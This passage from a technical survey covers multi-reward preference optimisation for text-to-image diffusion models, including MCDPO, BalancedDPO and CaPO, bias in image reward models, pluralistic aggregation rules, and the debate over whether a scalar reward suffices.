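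Evaluation scores for generated images show less damage. In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), training SDXL on a single label with Diffusion-DPO raised its CLIP score on Pick-a-Pic prompts from 0.361 to 0.372 and its ImageReward score from 0.51 to 0.76, while its aesthetic score stayed at 5.99. The main reason to separate the qualities is therefore that training could achieve more with the same pairs.

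### MCDPO: telling the model which qualities won

Jang and colleagues' method, Multi Reward Conditional DPO (MCDPO), gives the model the missing reasons as an extra input. For each pair it builds an outcome vector $\gamma$ with one entry per quality: $+1$ if the first image wins on that quality, $-1$ if it loses and $0$ for a tie. Write $s(x\mid\gamma)=\log\big(p_\theta(x\mid c,\gamma)/p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$. The loss is then

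$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta[s(x^w\mid\gamma)-s(x^l\mid\gamma)]\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta[s(x^l\mid-\gamma)-s(x^w\mid-\gamma)]\big)$$

In the boat example, $\gamma$ is $+1$ for aesthetics and $-1$ for adherence. The model learns to favour the one-boat picture under the condition "win on aesthetics, lose on adherence" and the two-boat picture under the opposite condition. To do both, it has to learn what distinguishes the two qualities. At generation time, the user requests a win on every quality.

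The method writes $\gamma$ out as words such as "win tie" and feeds them to the image model through extra attention layers. The first stage of training updates only these new layers, and the second updates the whole model. In both stages, the method randomly sets entries of $\gamma$ to zero so that an easy quality can't dominate. Without this zeroing in the second stage, the aesthetic win rate rose from 91.8% to 96.0%, but the CLIP win rate fell from 57.6% to 49.2%.

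Jang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and smaller open model, on 18% of Pick-a-Pic v2, or about 180,000 pairs. They compared several ways of using the same number of pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against the original model. Training did not use ImageReward or MPS, Zhang and colleagues' preference score. The average also includes PickScore, HPS v2 and the aesthetic score.

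| Training | CLIP | ImageReward | MPS | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, random pairs | 60.4 | 62.6 | 68.1 | 66.7 |
| Diffusion-DPO, conflict-free pairs only | 62.8 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| Conditional DPO, human label only | 46.8 | 75.9 | 73.2 | 73.5 |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 57.6 | 82.9 | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| Diffusion-DPO, conflicting pairs only | 56.4 | 56.6 | 61.9 | 59.0 |
| MCDPO, conflicting pairs only | 56.0 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 77.0 |

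MCDPO's average is 14.4 points above ordinary Diffusion-DPO's. But Diffusion-DPO gains 12 of those points when trained only on pairs where all five verdicts agree, and it then beats MCDPO on CLIP and almost equals it on MPS. This filtering discards 82% of the data, but that may not matter much where a developer can cheaply generate and score more pairs.

The conditional DPO row shows another part of the gain, which doesn't depend on a vector of qualities. This version uses MCDPO's architecture with the human label as the only quality, and it scores 6.8 points more than Diffusion-DPO. Much of this may come from guidance at generation time. The sampler makes one prediction under "win" and another under "lose", then exaggerates the difference, which ordinary Diffusion-DPO cannot do. When Jang and colleagues varied the strength of this guidance separately, MCDPO's average rose from 74.5% at the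 lowest setting to 79.8% at the highest.

The best evidence for MCDPO is in the last two rows. MCDPO reached 77.0% when trained on pairs whose verdicts conflict, while Diffusion-DPO reached 59.0%. The comparison is uneven, because Diffusion-DPO was trained on one label per pair and MCDPO on five. Jang and colleagues did not run DPO on a weighted sum of the same five verdicts, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the extra rewards and how much from keeping them separate.

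On SDXL, MCDPO used about 30,000 pairs and averaged 70.7% on Pick-a-Pic prompts, compared with 64.0% for the public Diffusion-DPO model, which used the full dataset. People also ranked MCDPO's images best when they compared five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 100 prompts. Its mean rank was 2.14, compared with 2.90 for the next best version and 3.28 for Diffusion-DPO. The ranking did not include the model trained on conflict-free pairs, which is the most important comparison.

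### BalancedDPO: a majority vote

*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty et al., 2026) keeps the single label but replaces the human choice with a majority vote of HPS, CLIP, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor. Metric $k$ contributes $s_k=+1$ if it scores the first image at least as high as the second and $-1$ otherwise, and the label is $s=\text{sign}(\sum_k s_k)$. Training then uses the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss with the majority's choice as the winner. The method also replaces the reference model with the current model every 100 steps, so that the model can move further from its starting point.

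A vote removes the problem of different scales. On images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the aesthetic score has a standard deviation of 0.105 and PickScore one of 0.0086, so in a raw sum the aesthetic score would count about twelve times as much. Tamboli and colleagues therefore tested a sum of raw scores and also a sum of normalised scores, with each metric rescaled using its mean and standard deviation in the batch. These are the win rates against Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts:

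| Label used in training | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choice (Diffusion-DPO) | 70.7 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 52.9 |
| CLIP alone | 11.5 | 57.9 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| PickScore alone | 80.5 | 58.3 | 43.8 | 47.8 |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Sum of normalised scores | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Majority vote | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| Majority vote, fixed reference model | 63.0 | 60.9 | 47.1 | 53.9 |

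The normalised sum is the fair comparison, and the vote beats it on all four metrics, by 1 to 7 points on three of them and by 36 points on CLIP. There are reasons to doubt the size of the CLIP gap. The vote's CLIP win rate is 20 points higher than that of a model trained on CLIP alone, and the model trained on PickScore alone lost to the original model on PickScore. The normalised-sum model also lost to the original on CLIP but beat Diffusion-DPO 60.5% of the time, even though Diffusion-DPO beat the original. Win rates can form such cycles, but together these results suggest that noise or poorly tuned baselines explain part of the gap.

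The last row is more damaging to the case for voting. With a fixed reference model, voting scored slightly higher than Diffusion-DPO on CLIP and aesthetics but clearly lower on HPS and PickScore. Voting alone did not improve on a single human label overall, so its advantage also depends on updating the reference model.

Tamboli and colleagues acknowledge that voting discards margins. If three metrics score one image slightly higher and the fourth scores it far lower, that image still wins. Voting also discards how closely the metrics agreed. For a three-to-one split, the sum of four separate DPO losses, one per metric, is lowest when the model gives the majority's choice a 75% chance of being preferred. After a vote, the loss keeps falling as that chance approaches 100%, as it would for a unanimous pair. Four metrics can also split two to two. The formula then gives $s=0$ and drops the pair,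 while the accompanying explanation implies that the second image wins. Tamboli and colleagues suggest weighting the votes when some metrics are more reliable. Unequal weights could break ties but would not restore the margins, and someone would have to choose the weights, which voting was meant to avoid.

A majority vote also favours metrics that resemble one another. In Jang and colleagues' data, PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIP correlate with each other at 0.42 to 0.47, but the aesthetic predictor barely correlates with any of them, so they can easily outvote it. This may be why SDXL trained with BalancedDPO beat the original model 98% of the time on HPS but only 44% of the time on aesthetics.

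All these results are measured with the same four metrics used in the vote. The evaluation also takes the best of five images for each metric, and the choice of procedure evidently affects the results. Tamboli and colleagues report that Diffusion-DPO beats SDXL on aesthetics 21% of the time on Pick-a-Pic prompts, while Jang and colleagues report 49%. Win rates can also make tiny differences look large. BalancedDPO's 64% win rate on PickScore corresponds to a rise in the average score from 0.1897 to 0.1899.

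### CaPO: calibrated rewards and Pareto fronts

Calibrated Preference Optimization (CaPO) puts rewards on a common scale without reducing them to votes. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, generate $N$ images for each prompt and convert every raw reward into an expected win rate against the other images:

$$R_{\text{ca}}(x_i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(r(x_i)-r(x_j)\big)$$

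An image with a calibrated reward of 0.8 should beat 80% of the original model's images on that quality. CaPO averages the calibrated rewards across qualities, and the difference between two images' averages becomes a numerical target. If $R_\theta$ is the model's implied reward, based on denoising errors as in Diffusion-DPO, the loss is

$$\big(R_{\text{ca}}(x^+)-R_{\text{ca}}(x^-)-\beta[R_\theta(x^+)-R_\theta(x^-)]\big)^2$$

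A pair with averages of 0.8 and 0.3 has a target of 0.5, while a pair with averages of 0.52 and 0.48 has a target of 0.04. CaPO therefore preserves the margins that BalancedDPO discards, and a nearly equal pair changes the model only slightly.

For each prompt, CaPO finds the upper Pareto front and a corresponding lower front of poor images, then pairs a preferred image from the upper front with a rejected one from the lower. This reduces conflict between the qualities but does not eliminate it. Suppose four images have adherence and aesthetic scores of (0.9, 0.4), (0.5, 0.8), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.45). The first two form the upper front and the others the lower. CaPO may then pair the first image with the last, although the last has a slightly higher aesthetic score. The training target is a single number, the difference between the two images' average scores (0.375), which doesn't show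 the small aesthetic loss.

Lee and colleagues used 100,000 prompts with 16 images each and no human labels. Their rewards were MPS for overall preference, VQAscore for prompt adherence and VILA for aesthetics. They compared selection by Pareto front with two alternatives. One chose the images with the highest and lowest sums of calibrated rewards, and the other trained a separate model on each reward and merged the three models' weights. They trained SDXL and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-M).

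| Base model | Method, all with the CaPO loss | MPS | VQAscore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | No training | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 |
| SDXL | Sum of rewards | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.258 |
| SDXL | Merged models | 11.44 | 0.835 | 6.259 |
| SDXL | Pareto fronts | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.340 |
| SD3-M | No training | 13.39 | 0.908 | 5.793 |
| SD3-M | Sum of rewards | 13.56 | 0.912 | 5.833 |
| SD3-M | Merged models | 13.60 | 0.911 | 5.896 |
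| SD3-M | Pareto fronts | 13.58 | 0.914 | 5.943 |

The front method beat the sum on every score, usually by a little. The sum achieved 89% of the front method's MPS gain on both models and 79% of its aesthetic gain on SDXL, but only 27% of its aesthetic gain on SD3-M. Since the sum baseline also used calibrated rewards, equal weights and the same loss, this comparison is cleaner than the tests of MCDPO and BalancedDPO. It suggests that a sum achieves most of the gain once its inputs have comparable scales.

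Adding rewards improved prompt adherence but reduced the gain in aesthetics. When Lee and colleagues trained SDXL with CaPO on VILA, an aesthetic reward, alone, it beat the original model 83.1% of the time on aesthetics but only 49.6% on prompt adherence. When they trained it on all three rewards, choosing training pairs from Pareto fronts, the win rates were 79.2% and 54.6%. Scores on GenEval, which was not a training reward, rose from 0.55 to 0.59 for SDXL and from 0.68 to 0.71 for SD3-M.

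Human raters saw smaller differences. With five raters for each of 200 prompts, CaPO beat the original SDXL 54.5% to 45.5% and Diffusion-DPO 52% to 48%. Even if all 1,000 judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about three points, so the lead over Diffusion-DPO could be chance. As instructed, raters also made a single choice based on both looks and prompt adherence, so the results don't show which of the two improved.

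### When reward models supply the labels

MCDPO, BalancedDPO and CaPO all get their separate preference labels from reward models, except for the human label in MCDPO. None of them can correct a fault that those models share. For example, HPS and the aesthetic predictor both failed to detect malformed objects in Hong and colleagues' test. Calibration does not help, because $\sigma$ is an increasing function, so if a reward model scores a flawed image above a better one for the same prompt, the flawed image still scores higher after calibration.

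Jang and colleagues concede that the accuracy of the reward models limits MCDPO. To test how well it tolerates labelling errors, they randomly flipped 10% or 20% of the outcomes for each quality, and the average win rate dropped by only about one point. But random errors tend to cancel out over many pairs, and the test does not cover consistent errors, such as those of a reward model that always favours saturated colours.

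*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that training on machine labels can make a model worse. It compares a model trained only on human labels with one trained on a mixture of 25% human labels and 75% labels from a vision-language model. Human raters favoured the first on visual quality, prompt following and general preference. A method that corrects for bias in the machine labels made up much of the difference. Its images beat those from the uncorrected mixture 57.3% of the time on visual quality and 54.1% on general preference, with no significant difference in prompt following.

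People could also supply the outcome vectors. Zhang and colleagues had three annotators rate each of 918,315 image pairs separately for aesthetics, detail, prompt alignment and overall quality. Even these ratings combine several qualities, since one score for aesthetics covers composition, colour and lighting. Meng and colleagues worked with painting experts to define 246 pairs of good and bad attributes, and point out that one picture often has both kinds, such as a strong radial composition with an unclear centre. They used an automated agent to label their 10,277 paintings in this much detail, which brings back the risk of machine error.

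## Whose preferences does a single reward favour?

A reward model such as PickScore gives an image the same score for every user, so a generator trained on it may serve people with minority tastes less well.

### A 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of users always prefer vivid pictures, 40% always prefer muted ones, and the untrained generator draws each style half the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all users' choices gives a vivid picture a 60% chance of beating a muted one, so it scores vivid pictures $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ points higher. By the formula behind DPO, the best model multiplies each picture's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the odds of a vivid picture become $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$.

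| Drift penalty $\beta$ | Vivid pictures (suit the 60%) | Muted pictures (suit the 40%) | Chance that a random user gets the preferred style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 60% |

As the penalty weakens, the average user gains ten points and the minority loses almost all of its points, even though the reward model predicts the overall vote correctly throughout.

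Normalisation can make a narrow majority count as much as a large one. If half the pictures in a Flow-GRPO group are vivid, half are muted, and they differ in no other way, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives every vivid picture an advantage of +1 and every muted one −1, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer vivid pictures.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as who is choosing. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give any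 option any score.

The majority does not always win under this rule. If the example also included a blurred picture, the 60% might rank the pictures vivid, muted, blurred, and the 40% might rank them muted, blurred, vivid. The vivid picture beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its count is 0.6. The muted picture beats the vivid one 40% of the time and the blurred one always, so its count is 0.7. Adding the blurred picture, which nobody ranks first, therefore puts the minority's favourite in first place.

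Raters can exploit this. If the majority pretended to like the muted picture least, its count would fall to 0.4 and the vivid picture would win. The choice of images to compare also matters, because extra copies of one picture can change the counts. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes earlier work that reweights the Bradley–Terry loss to make it robust to such copies.

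Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose one unit of benefit from reading it, while the other 20% gain ten. The average benefit is +1.2 units, but 80% of users prefer not to see the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it is given. They add that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

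Hidden context does less harm when it acts as random noise, such as careless clicking, than when it reflects a consistent difference in taste. If it adds the same kind of independent variation to every option, the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the ranking by average benefit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to detect such differences by outputting a range of scores for each option, for example as a mean and a variance. On language-model data, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores when raters judged helpfulness and 77% when they judged harmlessness, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two datasets. A developer could use the same method to find images that divide raters, without knowing who the raters are.

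### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda count at least respects unanimity. If everybody prefers one picture to another, the preferred picture gets the higher score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bradley–Terry training can lose this guarantee when the reward is linear (a weighted sum of fixed features).

Their proof uses three options and a near-copy of each, which can be illustrated with pictures and invented tastes. Picture A has brightness 2 and detail 1, B has brightness 1 and detail 1, and C has 0 for both. Each copy is darker than its original by a tiny amount $h$, and C's copy also has $h/2$ more detail. The majority, 60% of users, value brightness at 1 per unit and detail at 4 per unit, so they rank A above B above C. The other 40% care only about avoiding brightness, so they rank the pictures in reverse. Both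 groups prefer C's copy to C, the majority because it has more detail and the minority because it is darker.

The reward model has only two weights to fit all these choices. A beats B by 60 to 40, and B beats C by the same margin, so the best fit spaces their scores equally. Brightness by itself gives this spacing, since the three pictures have brightness 2, 1 and 0. When $h$ is small, training therefore puts a weight of about 0.27 on brightness and almost none on detail. C's copy is slightly darker than C, so it scores lower, although every user prefers the copy.

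The reversal concerns a tiny difference between two pictures and depends on having few features, but a neural network that learns its own features has much more freedom. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and suggest an alternative rule that ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes and never overrules a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm for linear rewards that produced fewer violations than Bradley–Terry training on synthetic and real data.

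### What a minority loses

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a lower limit on the cost to a particular group. They assume that people fall into distinct groups, that choices within each follow a Bradley–Terry model, and that rewards are linear in features of limited size. If $\phi^*$ are the weights of the pooled reward and $\phi_u^*$ those that fit group $u$ alone, then

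$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, $D$ limits the size of the features, and $\epsilon$ measures how far the group's choices stand apart from everybody else's. They derive a similar limit on how much reward the group loses compared with having a model trained for it alone. That limit rises as the group shrinks, as its tastes become more distinctive, and as the drift penalty weakens.

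No single model can be ideal for two groups that want different things. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for training on a single reward, but it holds whatever reward the model learned from. If one group wants vivid pictures and the other wants muted ones, a model that produces an even mix gives each user the wrong style half the time. A different training rule can only change how the shortfall is divided between the groups.

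Chakraborty and colleagues propose a max-min rule, which protects the worst-off group. Their algorithm assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, refits the models, and repeats. It then trains the generator, at each step, to increase the reward of the group whose expected reward is lowest. They tested the method on a language model, using GPT-4 to simulate users from two groups and later to judge the trained models against the original on 50 prompts.

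| Majority-to-minority ratio in training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min, two rewards | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Even a 2:1 ratio of majority to minority raters pushed the reward model's accuracy on minority choices below chance. The max-min run learned its rewards from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the single-reward result in the 1:1 row. Max-min gained eight points over that result for the second group, but only two and three points on two other pairs of groups, which is little evidence with 50 prompts. Training a single reward on equal numbers of raters had already recovered much of what the minority lost.

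### Measured bias in image reward models

The theorems do not show which people or styles current image rewards favour. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested this by leaving the generator unchanged and adjusting its starting noise to raise a reward. They started from noise that produced a person of a known race and gender, and used prompts that specified neither, such as "a photo of a doctor". Of the images that a CLIP-based classifier first labelled as non-White, it labelled 89.2% as White after optimisation with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. When the researchers lowered the reward instead, such images mostly stayed non-White, so the shift was not just a side effect of changing the noise. Optimising for PickScore raised the rate of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

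Pooling raters cannot be the whole explanation, because CLIP learned from images and captions, without preference raters. The reward models' starting networks and the images shown to raters may also contribute. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found gender and ethnic biases in human preference datasets and examined how these biases pass into image reward models.

Raters may also share a bias. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank faces described as all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even among the real ones, people tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive. They did this when told to judge fidelity, and more strongly when told to judge by aesthetic preference. The researchers then edited one facial attribute at a time in 100 photographs. The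 strength of the "attractive" edit correlated at 0.68 with the HPS v2.1 score and 0.64 with PickScore, but only 0.30 with ImageReward, whose raters were told to consider alignment, fidelity and harmlessness. If most people share this taste, giving each group its own reward will not remove the bias, but changing the question that raters answer might.

Some apparent biases depend on the test images. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened the skin in pictures while leaving everything else unchanged. The LAION aesthetic predictor strongly favoured darker skin on generated faces. On 210 real faces, it favoured lighter skin, but less than a sixth as strongly, and choosing the highest-scoring of four versions no longer shifted skin tone measurably. On real faces, HPS v2 still produced a small shift towards lighter skin, and PickScore produced a small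 shift towards darker skin. Xu notes that changing skin lightness is different from changing perceived race, so these results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues.

There is less evidence about style. Hong and colleagues' over-saturated pictures suggest that HPS favours vivid colour, but these audits do not compare how well a reward model predicts the choices of users with different stylistic tastes. That comparison would show how much the pooling in the theorems matters for images.

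### A vector of qualities and a vector of people

Scoring aesthetics and prompt adherence separately does not protect users who like muted pictures. Suppose a vivid and a muted picture both score 0.9 for adherence, and an aesthetic score averaged over all users gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The vivid picture Pareto-dominates the muted one, so it ranks first under any positive weights. If the vector instead has one entry per group of users, the vivid picture scores (1, 0) and the muted one (0, 1), and neither dominates.

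Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to combine the two kinds of vector. The reward is a list of quality scores, each person has a function that turns the list into a personal score, and another rule combines the personal scores. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a version in which every group accepts the same quality scores but weights them differently. This works when users disagree about whether looks matter more than accuracy, but if they disagree about what looks good, the list needs a more specific score, such as colour intensity, in place of the shared aesthetic score.

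Once each group has a score $u_g$, a weighted $p$-norm gives a range of rules for combining them:

$$W_p=\Big(\sum_g \alpha_g\,u_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1$$

Here $\alpha_g$ is the group's weight, and the scores must be positive. At $p=1$ this is the weighted average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more, and in the limit $p\to-\infty$ only the worst-off group's score matters. As $p$ approaches 0 the rule becomes a weighted geometric mean, known as Nash welfare. In the 60–40 example, let each group's score be the share of pictures in its preferred style. These are the best mixes:

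| Rule | Vivid pictures | Muted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ (average) | 100% | 0% |
| $p=0.5$ | 69% | 31% |
| $p\to0$ (Nash welfare) | 60% | 40% |
| $p=-1$ | 55% | 45% |
| $p\to-\infty$ (worst-off group) | 50% | 50% |

The worst-off rule ignores group size, so it would choose the same even mix if 99% of users liked vivid pictures, and that would make nearly everyone worse off. The average and the worst-off rule also need scores that are comparable between groups, and Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide them. Nash welfare avoids part of this problem, because multiplying one group's scores by a constant doesn't change which option is best. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) shows that its error bounds shrink with more data at the same rate under all three rules, so the choice between them is mainly about fairness.

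The rule must also apply to each group's results over many pictures. Each picture, whichever its style, scores zero for one group, so a worst-off rule applied picture by picture would rate both styles equally.

### Rewarding sets of images

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward whole sets of images. Each entry of their reward vector measures how clearly an image belongs to a category that the set should include, such as a colour or a perceived race. For a set of $k$ images and $D$ categories, the objective is

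$$G_k=\sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d\,\max_{i\le k}\, r_d(x_i)$$

Only the best image counts for each category, so a second good example adds little, while the first example of a missing category adds a lot. If every image belongs to exactly one category and category $d$ appears with probability $q_d$, the expected value is $\sum_d w_d[1-(1-q_d)^k]$. With equal weights, this is highest when all categories are equally likely if $k>1$, but it is constant if $k=1$, so training on it does not favour rare categories.

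In the simplest version of the update, only the highest-scoring image in each category receives credit, equal to its lead over the second-highest. The full method, MultiMaxPO, averages these margins over many subsets of a larger batch, subtracts a baseline and rescales each category's credits. It then sums each image's credits across categories into a single advantage, which makes it a form of late scalarisation.

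The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 prompts about people, using a reward based on CLIP's estimates of each image's membership in five perceived-race categories. They tested the model on 200 new prompts about occupations, generating 16 images for each. Their Fairness Score is 1 when all categories are equally common across the test images and 0 when every image belongs to the same category. A vision-language model and FairFace, a face classifier, served as held-out evaluators.

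| Training | Fairness by CLIP | By vision-language model | By FairFace | PickScore (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 | 0.784 |
| GRPO, each image scored alone | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 | 0.769 |
| GRPO, credit from category counts | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 | 0.784 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 | 0.793 |

The GRPO run that scored each image alone barely improved fairness, even though it also computed a separate advantage for each category before adding them. The gain in the last row therefore came from comparing images across a set. A vector of separate scores makes that comparison possible but does not ensure it. On FLUX.1-dev, another open model, the FairFace result rose from 0.387 to 0.581 but varied more between runs.

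Balance within individual sets improved less. All five categories appeared in 19% of the 16-image sets, up from 9%, compared with 86% for a perfectly even generator. Onoda and colleagues relied entirely on automatic classifiers, and their method cannot produce a category that the original model never generates. The categories also describe the people in the pictures rather than the users. If the reward had one entry per group of users, the same objective would favour a set containing both a vivid and a muted picture, but the researchers did not train on different users' tastes.

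## Can one number stand for several goals?

The average, Nash welfare and the worst-off rule all turn several scores into one number. Reinforcement-learning researchers disagree about how much such a number can represent. Their best-known exchange, from 2021, is about intelligent agents in general, but most of its arguments also apply to image generators.

### The reward-is-enough dispute

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that an agent could develop all the abilities we associate with intelligence by maximising reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, choose hiding places and remember them. Silver and colleagues expect the choice of reward to matter little. An agent that earned one point for each round pebble it collected might end up studying tides, using tools and persuading people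 to help.

"Reward is enough" (2021) discusses multiple goals only in passing. According to the paper, a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and multi-objective learning is a special case whose solutions usually do not generalise. The paper also distinguishes its hypothesis from the older reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of its four authors. Sutton's hypothesis is that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. The 2021 hypothesis concerns the abilities that emerge while an agent pursues one such goal.

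Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but object mostly to how it handles trade-offs. They argue that a weighted sum cannot reach some of the best compromises between goals, and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic goal, where any gain on the first priority outweighs every possible gain on the second. They also argue that an agent that receives only the combined number cannot prepare for a change in priorities. They add that animals pursue food, water and relief from pain through separate systems, and that an agent that collects pebbles without limit would be dangerous.

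Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective problems as a special case that a general method for maximising reward would cover, while Vamplew and colleagues treat a scalar as a vector with one entry. Neither point settles much, because an agent with a reward vector still needs a rule for ranking outcomes before it can choose. In the follow-up post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that their preferred agents also convert the vector into a number, though the agents do this themselves after receiving the whole vector.

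The developer of an image generator already has a capable model and wants a particular trade-off between goals, so the objections about trade-offs matter more here than the question of which abilities emerge. Most of those objections are to weighted sums or fixed weights, and a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum.

### What a weighted sum guarantees

Let $J_m(\pi)$ be the average score of generator $\pi$ on reward $m$, over all prompts and random seeds. Suppose every weight $w_m$ is positive and $\pi^*$ has the highest weighted sum $\sum_m w_m J_m$ of any available generator. Then no available generator Pareto-dominates $\pi^*$.

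The proof is short. If some $\pi$ did dominate it, then $J_m(\pi)\ge J_m(\pi^*)$ for every reward, with a strict inequality for at least one. Multiplying each inequality by its positive weight and adding them up gives

$$\sum_m w_m J_m(\pi) > \sum_m w_m J_m(\pi^*),$$

which contradicts the assumption that $\pi^*$ had the highest sum. The same argument works for single images.

The weights must be positive because a reward with zero weight could be improved without lowering the others or changing the sum. The result also requires an exact optimum, which real training does not reach. It covers only the rewards in the sum, so a generator that is Pareto-optimal on HPS and Grounding DINO can still draw bent tennis rackets.

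A drift penalty changes the guarantee slightly. If $\pi^*$ maximises $\sum_m w_m J_m$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model, another generator can dominate it on the rewards only by having a larger KL divergence. Suppose another method adjusts the same network and achieves a higher average on every reward in the sum than a weighted-sum run does. Then either the weighted-sum run stopped short of its optimum, or the other method moved the network further from the original model. The result would not show that the weighted sum had the wrong optimum.

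### Three images

The theorem does not work in reverse, since an option can be Pareto-optimal without having the highest weighted sum for any weights. Suppose a prompt asks for two boats at sunset, and three images have these invented scores for prompt adherence and aesthetics:

- A scores (1, 0). It has both boats, under a flat grey sky.
- B scores (0, 1). It has a magnificent sunset and no boats.
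- C scores (0.4, 0.4). It is passable on both counts.

Suppose image A scores 1 on adherence and 0 on aesthetics, image B scores 0 and 1, and image C scores 0.4 on both. Each image beats each of the others on one goal, so none dominates another. With weight $w$ on adherence and $1-w$ on aesthetics, the weighted sums are $w$ for A, $1-w$ for B and 0.4 for C. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so no weighted sum ranks C first.

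On a graph of the two scores, the straight line from A to B passes through (0.5, 0.5), and C lies in a dent below it. Vamplew and colleagues call this kind of dent a concave region of the Pareto front. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) call an option "supported" if it wins for some range of weights. C is unsupported because it doesn't win for any range.

Whether missing C is a mistake depends on whether the developer wants to compare average rewards or individual images. A generator that draws A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on both rewards, so it dominates a generator that always draws C. But every image from the mixed generator fails completely on one of the goals, and a user who wants one picture of two boats at sunset would probably choose C.

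| Generator | Average adherence | Average aesthetics | Lower of the two averages | Average of each image's lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half A, half B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

### Why mixing removes the dents

Any two generators $\pi$ and $\pi'$ can be mixed in the same way, by tossing a coin before each image to decide which one to use. If the coin selects $\pi$ with probability $p$, the mixture's average on each reward $m$ is $pJ_m(\pi)+(1-p)J_m(\pi')$. Changing $p$ therefore moves the mixture along the straight line between the two generators on the graph.

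If the developer can choose from all possible random policies, the set of achievable average rewards is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. For every point on the front of a convex set, there are nonnegative weights under which no other point has a higher weighted sum. The claim that weighted sums miss parts of the front is therefore wrong for average rewards when every random policy is available.

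Several points can tie for the highest sum. With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of the two score 0.5, so maximizing the sum does not favor the even mixture. If the weight on adherence rises to 0.51, the best generator produces only A. A developer adjusting the weights to find a balance could see the model jump from one extreme to the other.

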